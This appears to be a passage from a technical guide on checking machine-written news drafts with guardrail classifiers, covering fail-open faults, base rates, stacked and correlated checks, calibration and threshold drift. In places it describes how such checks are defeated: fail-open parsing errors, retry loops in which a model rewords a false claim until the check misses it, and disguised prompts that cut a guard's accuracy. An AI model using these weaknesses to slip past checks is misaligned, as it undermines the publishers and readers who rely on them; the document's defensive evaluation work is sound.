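
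NVIDIA suggests pieces of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as hallucination detection. Pieces of 128 tokens arrive sooner, but a check may miss a violation that spans two of them.

Neither setting suits a full article. A 600-word feature is about 800 tokens long, or four standard pieces. If the council approves a scheme in the headline but refuses it in the last paragraph, no check receives both statements. Masking is also difficult because software can't rewrite words it has already sent, and the toolkit rejects most configurations that combine masking with streaming.

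A publisher avoids all of this by waiting for the complete draft and then calling `check()`. It also doesn't need speculative generation, an experimental option that lets the model start writing before the input checks finish. This option shortens the wait for chat users but wastes the text generated for any request that turns out to be unsafe.

### Failing open and failing closed

Sometimes a check produces no verdict, for example because the judge model is offline or its answer is in a format that the toolkit can't read. A guardrail that then lets the text through fails open, and one that holds the text back fails closed.

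In version 0.24, NVIDIA fixed several cases of failing open, where text passes because a check malfunctions. IORails used to count text as safe when a guard model's answer was unreadable, and the web version of `check()` could return a pass when the requested type of rail could not run. Both now report an error. IORails also now stops the stream if an output check malfunctions during streaming.

Guard models word their labels differently, so the toolkit can fail to parse their answers. The next update, 0.24.1, corrected how it parses answers from NVIDIA's own guard model, Nemotron 3.5. Under the old behaviour, a publisher that switched to a guard model with an unfamiliar format could have passed every draft without a real check, and its records would have shown only successes.

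The toolkit blocks the text if the model returns an empty answer. This can happen with reasoning models, which write out their working first and may reach their length limit before they get to "Yes" or "No". The toolkit's default limit is 1,024 tokens, so the example configuration raises it to 2,048 to avoid blocking good drafts for this reason.

Failing closed is usually right for published text, but it delays publication. If the regional publisher produces its 10,000 items evenly through the day and the judge model is offline for an hour, about 400 drafts have to wait. Failing open would publish them all, including about four breaches at a base rate of 1%. Most council stories can wait an hour, but urgent items such as flood warnings can't, so the publisher could hold everything by default and alert an editor to release those by hand. Some integrations let the developer decide what happens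 when the external service fails, including the rail for F5's AI Guardrails, a commercial scanner.

The two engines handle faults differently. IORails returns BLOCKED with an internal-error message, so that staff don't mistake a technical fault for a breach. On LLMRails, which the housing example needs, most faults also produce an internal-error message, but a failed call to the judge model can raise an error in the publisher's own software. If that software is set to continue after errors, the system fails open and publishes text that the judge model hasn't checked. The safest rule is to publish only after an explicit PASSED. Because no rail in the example rewrites text, a MODIFIED result would also mean that something had gone wrong.

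A PASSED result, however, doesn't always mean that a check ran. If the software doesn't set `check_facts`, the source check does nothing and the draft continues. On IORails, an output check also returns PASSED when the draft is missing or empty. NVIDIA advises developers to make sure there is text to check before calling the function.

A regular test would catch many of these faults. Every hour, the publisher could submit a draft with a vote count that contradicts the minutes and confirm that the source check blocks it. The publisher could also disconnect the judge model, or leave out the minutes, and see whether any text gets through. LLMRails also needs such a test after every installation, because a missing optional software package doesn't cause a fault until a text first reaches the rail that uses it.

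### Guardrails AI and cloud services

Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails differ mainly in how they repair text. Guardrails AI, an open-source tool, prompts a model to correct a failed answer. A NeMo rail can change a draft only if the check supplies the replacement, which works for masking a telephone number but not for rewriting a false paragraph. The publisher can use both tools, because NeMo Guardrails can run Guardrails AI's checks as rails.

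Amazon's guardrail layer is a cloud service, so the publisher has no guardrail software to install or update. AWS's *Concepts* describes an interface that lets the customer choose the checks for each request. A publisher could use this to apply stricter checks to court reports than to match reports. But a check left out of a request doesn't run, and AWS doesn't treat the omission as an error as long as the request includes at least one check. A programming mistake could therefore remove a check from every court report without warning.

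NeMo Guardrails keeps the list of rails in a file that an editor can read and a programmer can compare with earlier versions. A publisher that runs the judge models on its own computers can also keep unpublished drafts there, though a rail that calls Google, Cisco or OpenAI still sends them out. The publisher has to install updates, write its own tests and notice when a check stops working. A small newsroom that needs only standard filters may find a cloud service easier to run safely, while one with house rules and source checks has more reason to take on this work.

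## Thresholds, base rates and stacked checks

Even when every check runs properly, some breaches get through and some good drafts are stopped. Suppose the regional publisher's check has 90% recall and a 3% false-positive rate. These assumptions are generous, since the faithfulness checker GauntletScore did worse on both measures when checking summaries of council meetings.

On an ordinary day, 100 of the 10,000 drafts are breaches. The check catches 90 of them, and the other 10 reach readers. It also flags 3% of the 9,900 good drafts, which is 297. An editor who opens all 387 flagged drafts finds a real breach in only 23% of them. With π for the base rate, R for recall and F for the false-positive rate, the general formula is:

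precision = πR ÷ (πR + (1 − π)F)

The next table shows the same check at three base rates. The highest is 6.5%, which is the lowest rate of unfaithful summaries among the newest models on Vectara's leaderboard.

| Base rate | Breaches caught | Breaches published | Good drafts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 585 | 65 | 281 | 68% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 297 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 300 | 3% |

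A better writing model therefore lowers the check's precision. At a base rate of 0.1%, readers see only one breach a day, but an editor opens about 33 good drafts for every real breach found. The check would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9% to reach even 50% precision at the 1% base rate, and about 0.09% at the 0.1% base rate.

Benchmarks often hide this problem because about half of their texts are breaches. On such a benchmark, the publisher's check would have 97% precision.

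### What each error costs

Lowering the threshold catches more breaches but also flags more good drafts. To compare the two errors, Hu uses a simple cost formula:

cost = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here λ is how many times worse it is to miss a breach than to flag a good text. If the publisher automatically blocks every flagged draft, it loses 297 good items to stop 90 breaches. This is worthwhile only if publishing a breach is more than 3.3 times as bad as losing a good item. At a base rate of 0.1%, it would have to be 33 times as bad. A libel is probably that bad and a mild insult in a match report probably isn't, so the publisher needs a separate threshold for each kind of breach.

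Hu used the formula to compare general models as moderators and found that OLMo-2-7B had the lowest cost when breaches were rare. It wrongly flagged 10% of harmless texts, compared with 19% for Qwen2.5-32B, but it missed 54% of harmful ones, compared with 9% for Qwen. Of the publisher's 10,000 drafts, OLMo would flag 970 good ones and let through 54 breaches, while Qwen would flag 1,841 good ones and let through nine breaches.

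The comparison leaves out the option of running no check, which would let through all 100 breaches but flag nothing. At a 1% base rate, running no check does the least harm overall until a published breach is about 20 times as bad as a flagged good draft. Above that ratio Qwen does the least harm, so OLMo is never the best choice. The benchmark contains many texts chosen to be difficult, so both models would probably raise fewer false alarms on council news.

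### False alarms on ordinary text

The false-positive rate also depends heavily on the text. *PGuard* (2026), from a research team at Alibaba, presents a detector that reads the generating model's internal activations. The team tested this detector and several separate guard models on two collections of text, treating both collections as harmless. Alpaca contains machine-written instructions with answers, and WildChat contains real people's conversations with ChatGPT. The table gives the share of responses each detector flagged.

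| Detector | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| PGuard, six versions | 0.14–0.24% | 4.43–5.44% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 0.46% | 3.94% |
| WildGuard (7B) | 0.35% | 1.43% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 1.15% | 10.42% |

PGuard flagged an average of 2.3% to 2.8% of responses and 3.7% to 5.1% of users' requests, but these averages don't match the rates in either collection. One version flagged 0.21% of the Alpaca responses and 4.43% of the WildChat ones. On the publisher's 9,900 good drafts, those rates would produce 21 and 439 false alarms. With 90% recall, precision would be 81% at the lower rate and 17% at the higher one. Some of the flagged WildChat conversations may really have been harmful, since they came from ordinary users.

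Harmless text that looks dangerous causes many more false alarms. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on harmless requests such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of them, compared with 0.6% of Alpaca requests and 5.5% of WildChat requests in the PGuard tests. Qwen3Guard flagged 20%, Llama Guard 4 flagged 7%, and the smallest Granite Guardian flagged 72%.

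Crime and court reports are full of such wording. The publisher should therefore measure false alarms separately for court reports, match reports and council items, using drafts that editors have already approved.

### What a second check adds

Suppose the publisher adds a second check with the same error rates and blocks a draft if either check flags it. A breach then gets through only if both checks miss it. If their errors are independent, both miss 10% × 10% = 1% of breaches, so one breach reaches readers each day instead of ten.

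Errors are often correlated, because a breach that is hard for one check may be hard for the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula. With miss rates m₁ and m₂ and a correlation of ρ between the misses:

both miss = m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of breaches, both miss the same breach in 1% + 9% × ρ of cases, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. That is 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if they fail on exactly the same texts.

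False alarms add up when a draft must pass both checks. If the false alarms are independent, a good draft passes both checks 97% × 97% = 94.1% of the time, so the combined false-positive rate is 5.9%. The publisher could instead block only drafts that both checks flag, which would reduce false alarms but miss more bad drafts. The next table shows the daily results for both rules, assuming that misses and false alarms have the same correlation.

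| Correlation | Breaches published, block on either flag | Good drafts blocked, block on either flag | Breaches published, block only on both | Good drafts blocked, block only on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 585 | 19 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 441 | 14.5 | 153 |
| 1 | 10 | 297 | 10 | 297 |

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlation reduces the benefit of a second check without removing it. At a correlation of 0.5, the second check still stops 4.5 of the 10 breaches that the first one misses. The formula assumes that both checks run on the same text, so it no longer applies if one of them masks or rewrites part of the draft before the other runs.

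Blocking a draft on any single flag rejects more good drafts as the number of checks grows. If the publisher had 20 house rules, each with its own check and an independent 3% false-positive rate, 46% of good drafts would trigger at least one flag.

Requiring two flags works well when a fast check screens all the text and a slower one reviews only what the first flags. In a test of this arrangement on Alpaca responses, *PGuard* flagged 0.215%, or about one in 465. A guard model that reasons in writing reviewed only those and reduced the share blocked to 0.056%. It couldn't catch breaches that PGuard missed, so a publisher using this design should set the first threshold low and rely on the second check to remove false alarms.

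### When checks make the same mistakes

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real checks fail together. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database, and 560 of them should have been blocked. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time, a correlation of about 0.43 between their errors.

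A set of 174 pattern-matching rules missed 13.4%. Combined with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. The rules and the judge work so differently that they rarely missed the same action.

A check's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other checks. Yang combined four judges in every possible group of three, then counted the extra dangerous actions stopped by adding either the rules or the fourth judge. Across the four groups, the rules added 86 catches and the fourth judge added 22. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but added no catches to the groups, because the judges already caught everything the new rules did. These counts treat an action sent to a person for review as missed. If such actions count as caught, the rules add 31 and the fourth judge 21, so the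 rules' advantage depends partly on whether a person is available to review them.

Agents' commands often contain fixed strings that a rule can match, but a politely worded insinuation has no such strings. The rules also missed 53% of dangerous actions in a field they weren't written for. A newspaper could still get some of the same benefit by using software to check the committee, date and vote count against the minutes, and a language model to judge the wording.

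Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a task closer to faithfulness checking. Nine language models from seven families decided whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 pairs, 100 people had already given their answers, and the majority answer counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

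effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With k = 9 judges and an error correlation of ρ = 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the pairs. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one pair in 1,000. Majority voting was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges gave the same answer, that answer was right 91% of the time.

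Kohli deliberately included many pairs that people disagreed on, so the models' error rates were much higher than they would be on simple council items. But the correlation was similar on two other sets of questions, where the models were more accurate.

Choosing judges from different companies may not prevent them from missing the same breaches. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. Using a judge from another developer is still sensible, but the publisher should run both judges on the same known breaches and count how many both miss.

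### Rewriting until a draft passes

Software can send a flagged draft back to the writing model and check each new version until one passes. Drafts then don't have to wait for an editor, but with every new version there is another chance that the check will miss a breach.

Suppose the minutes of one meeting are so confusing that 90% of the model's drafts contain a breach. On a single attempt, the chance of getting a draft that has a breach and passes is 90% × 10% = 9%, and the chance of getting a good draft that passes is 10% × 97% = 9.7%. The check flags the other 81.3%. With unlimited retries, some draft eventually passes, and the chance that it contains a breach is 9 ÷ (9 + 9.7), or 48%.

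| Maximum attempts | Breach published | Good draft published | No draft passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 81% |
| 3 | 22% | 24% | 54% |
| 10 | 42% | 45% | 13% |
| Unlimited | 48% | 52% | 0% |

A passing draft of this item has a 48% chance of being a breach, whichever attempt produced it. Retrying makes it more likely that a draft passes, but doesn't make a passing draft more reliable. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same point about programs that a model generates repeatedly until one passes automated tests. When they accounted for the harm of accepting wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below 10.

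The effect on a day's output depends on how the breaches are spread across items. Suppose 100 items are as hard as this one and the other 9,900 have breaches in only 0.1% of drafts. The first drafts contain about 100 breaches, as before. About 10 breaches reach readers if each item gets one attempt, compared with about 49 if retries are unlimited. Of those 49, 48 come from the hard items.

The attempt number is therefore a useful warning sign. In this example, 0.1% of the drafts that pass on the first attempt are breaches, compared with 2.4% on the second and 28% on the third. A publisher that allows one retry and then sends the item to an editor would cut the editor's queue from 387 drafts to about 76, but publish about 17 breaches instead of 10.

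These figures assume that each new draft has the same chance of a breach, that the check's errors on successive drafts are independent, and that the model isn't told what was wrong. Explaining the fault clearly could make the next draft much better. But the model could also reword the false claim until the check misses it, which would make retries more dangerous than the table shows.

### Calibration

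If publishing a breach is 20 times as bad as holding back a good draft, the publisher should hold every draft whose probability of being a breach is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. To apply this rule, the publisher needs a calibrated classifier, whose scores work as probabilities. Among the texts it scores at 0.8, for example, 80% are breaches. Perspective's scores were not calibrated on election tweets.

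Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group a classifier's verdicts by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. Suppose a check gives 900 verdicts with 95% confidence, of which 93% are right, and 100 verdicts with 80% confidence, of which 60% are right. The ECE is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 percentage points.

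A low ECE doesn't make a check useful. If 1% of drafts are unsafe, a check that calls every draft safe with 99% confidence has an ECE of zero and catches none of the unsafe ones. In Hu's tests, OLMo had both the lowest ECE and the highest miss rate of the five ranked general models.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compares two guards for text and images. ResponseGuard gives a score directly, while GuardReasoner-VL writes out its reasoning first. Their average F1 scores for judging responses were almost the same, at 77.3% and 76.6%. ResponseGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%. 99.8% of GuardReasoner-VL's scores were almost exactly 0 or 1, which left hardly any room to adjust its threshold. When the false-positive rate was capped at 1%, GuardReasoner-VL kept about a tenth of its recall.

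This is a serious drawback for a publisher with few breaches, which needs a low false-positive rate. Na tested only one family of reasoning guards, so the publisher should check the spread of any guard's scores before choosing it. Even when scores are adjustable, the threshold can be set badly. ResponseGuard interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers at the 0.5 threshold that Na used to stop harmful answers while a chatbot was writing them.

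Temperature scaling can correct overconfidence. It converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a constant called the temperature, and converts the result back. Hu fitted temperatures from 2.7 to 9.0 for general models. A temperature of 2.7 turns a confidence of 99% into about 85%, and 9.0 turns it into about 62%. The scaling reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For ResponseGuard, a single temperature reduced ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

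Temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking of texts by score, so it can't help identify the drafts that most need review. Hu tested how well each model's confidence scores identify such drafts by removing the half of the texts with the lowest scores. The error rate on the remaining texts fell from 17% to 8% for Gemma-2-9B but was still 25% for OLMo.

A classifier calibrated on a benchmark also needs adjusting for the publisher's base rate of unsafe text. LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' guard model, estimates how likely a text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then compares the two. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard. Its average F1 was also slightly higher, at 84.9% against 82.8%, although Qwen3Guard was better at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones. Qwen3Guard's lower F1 is therefore partly due to the fixed threshold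 of 0.5, which a publisher can change.

Like Perspective's scores, LLaDA-Guard's probability is too high for a publisher with few breaches, because it assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If 1% of drafts are breaches, a score of 0.9 means that a draft has about an 8% chance of being one. To hold every draft with at least a 5% chance, the publisher would need a threshold of about 0.83. This assumes that the model's estimates are as good for news items as for the chat texts in the benchmarks.

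### Resetting the threshold after an update

A threshold that works today may fail after a model update. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a later version without changing the probe or threshold.

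In 10 of the 18 main tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would increase false alarms on the publisher's 9,900 good drafts from 100 to almost 1,500. In another test, the probe became too permissive, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%.

The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before. The chance that a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one changed by less than 0.6 percentage points in every main test. If an update raises all scores by the same amount, the ranking stays the same while many more good texts cross the threshold, so a publisher that monitors only ranking quality would miss the extra false alarms.

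Changing the writing model doesn't directly affect a guard model that reads only the finished text. But the new writing model may produce different kinds of drafts, with a different base rate and share of false alarms. Updating the guard can change every score, as Perspective's users found.

A publisher that has kept a set of approved drafts can easily fix this by scoring them with the new version and picking the threshold that gives the false-positive rate it wants. With 1,000 drafts and a target of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. In nine of Shire and Kim's tests, resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target.

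Those were averages over many random samples. In a single sample, only ten drafts determine the threshold, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.7%. With 5,000 drafts the range would be roughly 0.7% to 1.3%.

The stored drafts also have to be good. A random sample of 1,000 unread drafts would contain about ten breaches at the publisher's base rate. If nine of those breaches had scores in the top ten, a threshold meant to flag 1% of good drafts would flag only about 0.1%, and the check would miss more breaches than intended.

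Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but not necessarily recall. In one test, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. The publisher also needs known breaches to measure recall. It can't easily find them by reading drafts that passed, since only about one in 1,000 of those is a breach. It can build a test set faster by saving every breach that editors find and making false versions of accurate drafts.

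### How much the guardrail contributes

A low rate of breaches in published text may make a guardrail look more effective than it is. In the running example, about 99.9% of published items comply with the policy, but 99% of the drafts complied before any check. Similarly, a chatbot may decline harmful requests because of its guardrail or because of the model's training.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, count guardrail blocks separately from the generating model's own refusals. Their guardrail replaces each blocked answer with a fixed message, so software can count blocks by searching for that exact wording. A judge model then counts refusals among the remaining answers, so no answer is counted as both.

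The guardrail accounted for 0%, 41–45% or 99% of all refusals, depending on what it was given to read. Where its share was 41–45%, it blocked 28 to 30 of every 100 harmful requests, and the model refused another 34 to 44. In a separate comparison, one protected system declined all 100 requests, and its guardrail had blocked 99 of them. Another system declined 91, but its guardrail had blocked none because the requests were in images and that guardrail could read only text.

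The share still overstates what the guardrail adds if the model would have refused the same requests anyway. The researchers measured the difference by also running the requests without a guardrail. An operator can run the same comparison before buying a guardrail, and should include harmless requests to see how many good answers the guardrail would block.

A publisher that uses a stack of checks can run each one separately on every draft, save the verdicts and, for each check, count the breaches that only that check caught. If a check catches nothing that the others miss, removing it lets through no extra breaches among the tested drafts and may reduce false alarms.

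## What a classifier cannot judge from the text alone

All of these measurements need somebody to say which drafts are breaches, and they describe only the drafts in the test. A publisher that relies on filters is therefore assuming more than a low error rate. Its case depends on four premises:

1. A checker can tell from a text alone whether the text is acceptable.
2. Competent people agree on the right verdict.
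3. The texts that the checker meets in use resemble those in its test set.
4. The checker understands a text at least as well as its writer did.

Each premise is true of some texts. How often it fails, and how much a publisher can do about it, varies a good deal.

### The same sentence in two publications

| Sentence | Acceptable in | Not acceptable in |
|---|---|---|
| "The defendant has two earlier convictions for burglary." | A report after the verdict | A report during an English jury trial, where it could prejudice the jury |
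| "Tarnside oat bars are the best breakfast in the county." | The company's own website | The regional publisher's news pages |
| "Halve the dose if you feel dizzy." | A leaflet for patients on one particular medicine | A general health column |

If a sentence is acceptable in one context but not in another, a classifier that reads only the sentence has to give the same verdict in both, so it will be wrong in one of them however well its developers trained it.

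Policies often conflict. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model that reads written policies, points out that one policy may permit or even promote what another forbids. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) collected 67,545 different rules from 5,225 Reddit communities. However, *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) works with eight kinds of comment that the vast majority of popular Reddit communities reject, such as those with misogynistic slurs. A classifier that reads only the text is most useful for detecting such widely rejected comments.

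The correct label for a text can also change when an organisation revises its policy. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, collected 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women from the Chinese social network RedNote, and moderators sorted them into four levels of risk. A revised policy with new exemptions then changed the correct label for 10,000 of the posts, and a fine-tuned model's average precision fell from 77% to 65%. That is roughly what the model would score if it kept applying the old policy and so got nearly all the relabelled posts wrong.

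One response is to give the checker the policy and the context. Lu and colleagues' system compares each post with past cases and takes a vote among the labels of those cases. Its average precision was 85% before the revision and 83% once the past cases included the new labels. No model needed retraining, but experts had to relabel the affected cases.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025) found in *CASE-Bench* that context strongly affects people's judgements. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's page on the benchmark, it places each of 450 harmful-looking requests in one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each version. Seven language models from 2023 and 2024 judged the same versions and matched the majority 78% to 89% of the time. The commercial models were often too strict about requests in safe contexts.

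Real moderation decisions are harder. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) report results on pairs of Reddit comments from the same discussion, where only one comment in each pair broke a rule. A model had to name the broken rule or answer that there was none. They also tested Jev, which chooses among set answers instead of writing text, both with and without giving it five similar past decisions.

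| Test | Model | What the model also received | Correct without it | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, many communities | GPT-5.2 | The comment's context | 55.0% | 57.7% |
| Reddit, many communities | Jev | Past decisions | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Reddit, six large communities | Jev | Past decisions | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | Jev | Past decisions | 29.4% | 51.6% |

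On the Reddit pairs, answering "no rule broken" every time would score 50%, and GPT-5.2 scored only a little higher with the context. Past decisions helped Jev more, although a similar model called Laya did slightly worse with them in the six large communities. Using past decisions can also repeat old mistakes and biases.

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that no written policy can settle these questions, because language changes, a verdict may depend on intention, and communities work out what their rules mean through discussion and appeals. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* is more optimistic, since models given the policy outperformed the moderation systems now in use. But it acknowledges that a model needs the rest of the conversation to recognise bullying, and needs outside sources to check facts.

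A publisher has an advantage over a social network because it already knows much of the context. Its software can pass the checker the information that an item is for the news pages and that the trial is still going on, and it can look up what editors decided about similar drafts. But if nobody has entered the date the trial started, the checker will lack that information.

### Harms spread across many items

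Some harms arise only when texts are read together. Suppose one court report names a man convicted of abusing a relative. Another leaves out his name but says the victim was his daughter. Either report alone protects the girl, but anyone who reads both can identify her. British journalists call this jigsaw identification. A check that receives one item at a time will pass both. Software could prevent this by retrieving everything already published about the case and checking it together with the new draft.

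Slanted coverage is harder to catch because there may be no particular pair of items to compare. The regional publisher might run 400 stories about planning disputes and quote the developer before the residents in 60% of them. Each story is accurate, quotes both sides and could be defended by an editor. If the order were random, the share would fall between 45% and 55% about 95% of the time, so 60% is very unlikely to be chance, though it easily could be in a sample of 20 stories.

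Research on fiction suggests that language models produce such patterns. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026) cites earlier work in which generated stories often left out minority groups or gave them subordinate roles when the prompt didn't specify anyone's identity. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (2025) examined about 150,000 children's stories by five models and found that the larger models followed known human stereotypes more closely. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) adds that the plot can be biased as well as the wording. A model drafting from council minutes has much less to invent than one writing a story, so its slant may be weaker.

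A publisher has to look across many outputs to find a slant. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) suggests asking the same question of each one, such as "Is the main protagonist a man?", and comparing the average answer with a reference, such as a large collection of Netflix sitcoms. For planning stories, the publisher could ask who speaks first. It would have to choose its own reference, and an even split isn't necessarily fair if one side bears much more of the blame.

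The count gives no reason to block any one of the 400 stories. The publisher would have to change the prompt or the sources and count again a month later.

### How often people agree

For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people judged whether prompts and the responses to them were harmful, and they agreed on 92.57% of the pairs. Most pairs were harmless, however, so two people who marked as many pairs as they did, but at random, would have agreed about 78% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

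κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.664 for the two people here, one of whom marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other 103. If the sample was 1,050 pairs, which fits the percentages, both people marked 93 pairs and at least one marked 171, so they agreed on only 54% of the pairs that either considered harmful.

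At a publisher with few breaches, two editors may agree on 99% of drafts because nearly all of them are fine, and still disagree about half of the drafts that might be breaches.

Automatic judges also disagree. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three guard models agreed with one another at kappas between 0.47 and 0.66. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), five language models labeled responses about drugs and weapons, and every pair disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. A publisher that replaces its guard model may therefore get different verdicts on many borderline drafts, even if both models are equally accurate on a benchmark.

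Adding raters helps with some of this, depending on why they disagree. Oesterling and colleagues also studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 123 people. Some raters marked a harmless reply as unsafe because the user's message was offensive, which clearer instructions could prevent. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, and the policy didn't specify whether that was acceptable. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, college-educated raters as a group considered it unsafe, while those with a high school education or less considered it safe. A majority vote gives each case a single label, but it hides why raters disagreed and discards the minority's view.

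The measured gains from better labels are modest. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) had people relabel prompts that a strong guard model had misjudged. The raters had a kappa of only 0.55, though when they disagreed it was usually by one step on a four-point scale. Training a classifier on the new labels raised its F1 from 80.0% to 81.1%, and adding the raters' notes on the user's intent raised it to 82.2%.

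Developers can also try to predict each rater's answer separately. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 15 ways of doing this on 46 datasets. The predictions were worse for people who often disagreed with others, the same people whose views a majority vote leaves out. Having more ratings from a person made no significant difference.

Wróbel and colleagues kept raters' disagreement in the training data for their Polish classifier. Seven or eight volunteers rated a typical text, and the model learned to predict the share who objected. A publisher could send drafts with middling scores to an editor. The publisher also needs less agreement than a researcher does, because its editor can decide what the policy means. DynaGuard's developers removed ambiguous rules, which makes agreement easier, but readers with different values may still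 object to the editor's decision.

### New fields, languages and benchmarks

A general guard model may not recognise the harm in a request for ways to hide large "haircuts", an example from *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, March 2026). In finance, a haircut is a cut in the value that a lender assigns to an asset. Choi, Kim and colleagues built a test of 2,275 financial, medical and legal texts and compared the results with those on public benchmarks. The table shows F1 scores for responses, in percent.

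| Checker | Average of five public benchmarks | Finance | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7B) | 78.8 | 82.4 | 62.8 | 83.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 66.8 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 80.4 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 58.0 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 9.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 33.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Microsoft's Azure filter | 30.7 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| ExpGuard (7B) | 78.5 | 96.7 | 86.2 | 92.4 |

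Some checkers failed almost completely on specialised text, but Llama Guard 3 did better on it than on the public benchmarks. WildGuard, which had the highest public average, lost 16 points on medicine and gained a few on finance and law. A publisher couldn't have predicted these differences from the public scores. *Poly-Guard* (2025) likewise found that 19 guardrails had different strengths across eight fields. Azure's filter caught 13% of the breaches in one area and none in another.

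Choi and colleagues measured how much training on specialised text helps ExpGuard by leaving that text out. F1 on specialised prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, but F1 on responses fell only from 92.7% to 92.0%. The specialised examples therefore added less than a point for a publisher, which mainly checks output.

ExpGuard's lead is also partly due to the test, which its developers made in much the same way as the specialised training data. Language models supplied the first labels, and experts checked only the finance labels. One text labelled harmful explains how to profit from differences between bookmakers' odds. The developers acknowledge that this isn't always illegal, and a racing paper might print it.

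Accuracy can fall even further on new benchmarks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard's accuracy was 91.0% on published prompts and 33.8% on 145 new ones. The new prompts disguised harmful requests, so the drop reflects deliberate evasion as well as unfamiliar text. The model may also have seen some of the published prompts in training.

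The evidence on languages is mixed. Wróbel and colleagues ran several guard models on 3,000 ordinary Polish prompts and had people judge the flagged ones under each model's own policy. Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 9.3% of the acceptable prompts, and the smallest Qwen3Guard flagged 17.2%. Their own model, trained on Polish text, flagged 0.63%. On the regional publisher's 9,900 good drafts, these rates would mean about 920, 1,700 and 60 false alarms. They didn't measure recall, and they had no matching English sample to show how much of the problem was due to the language.

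On *TRACE*, by contrast, 17 of 18 guard models had a higher F1 for Chinese responses than for English ones. The exception, Llama Guard 4, scored 60% for Chinese and 64% for English. The prompts differed between the languages, and developers have far more Chinese training text than Polish, so this result is weak evidence about smaller languages.

A local test set lets a publisher find these losses before its readers do, and it can also guide repairs. The first version of the Polish classifier overreacted to texts about crime, so its developers corrected the threshold for that category. False alarms on ordinary prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, but recall on another set, made up almost entirely of crime-related prompts, fell from 70% to 56%. The developers accepted the lower recall to avoid annoying users, but a publisher of crime news might not accept it.

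### Small checkers and strong writers

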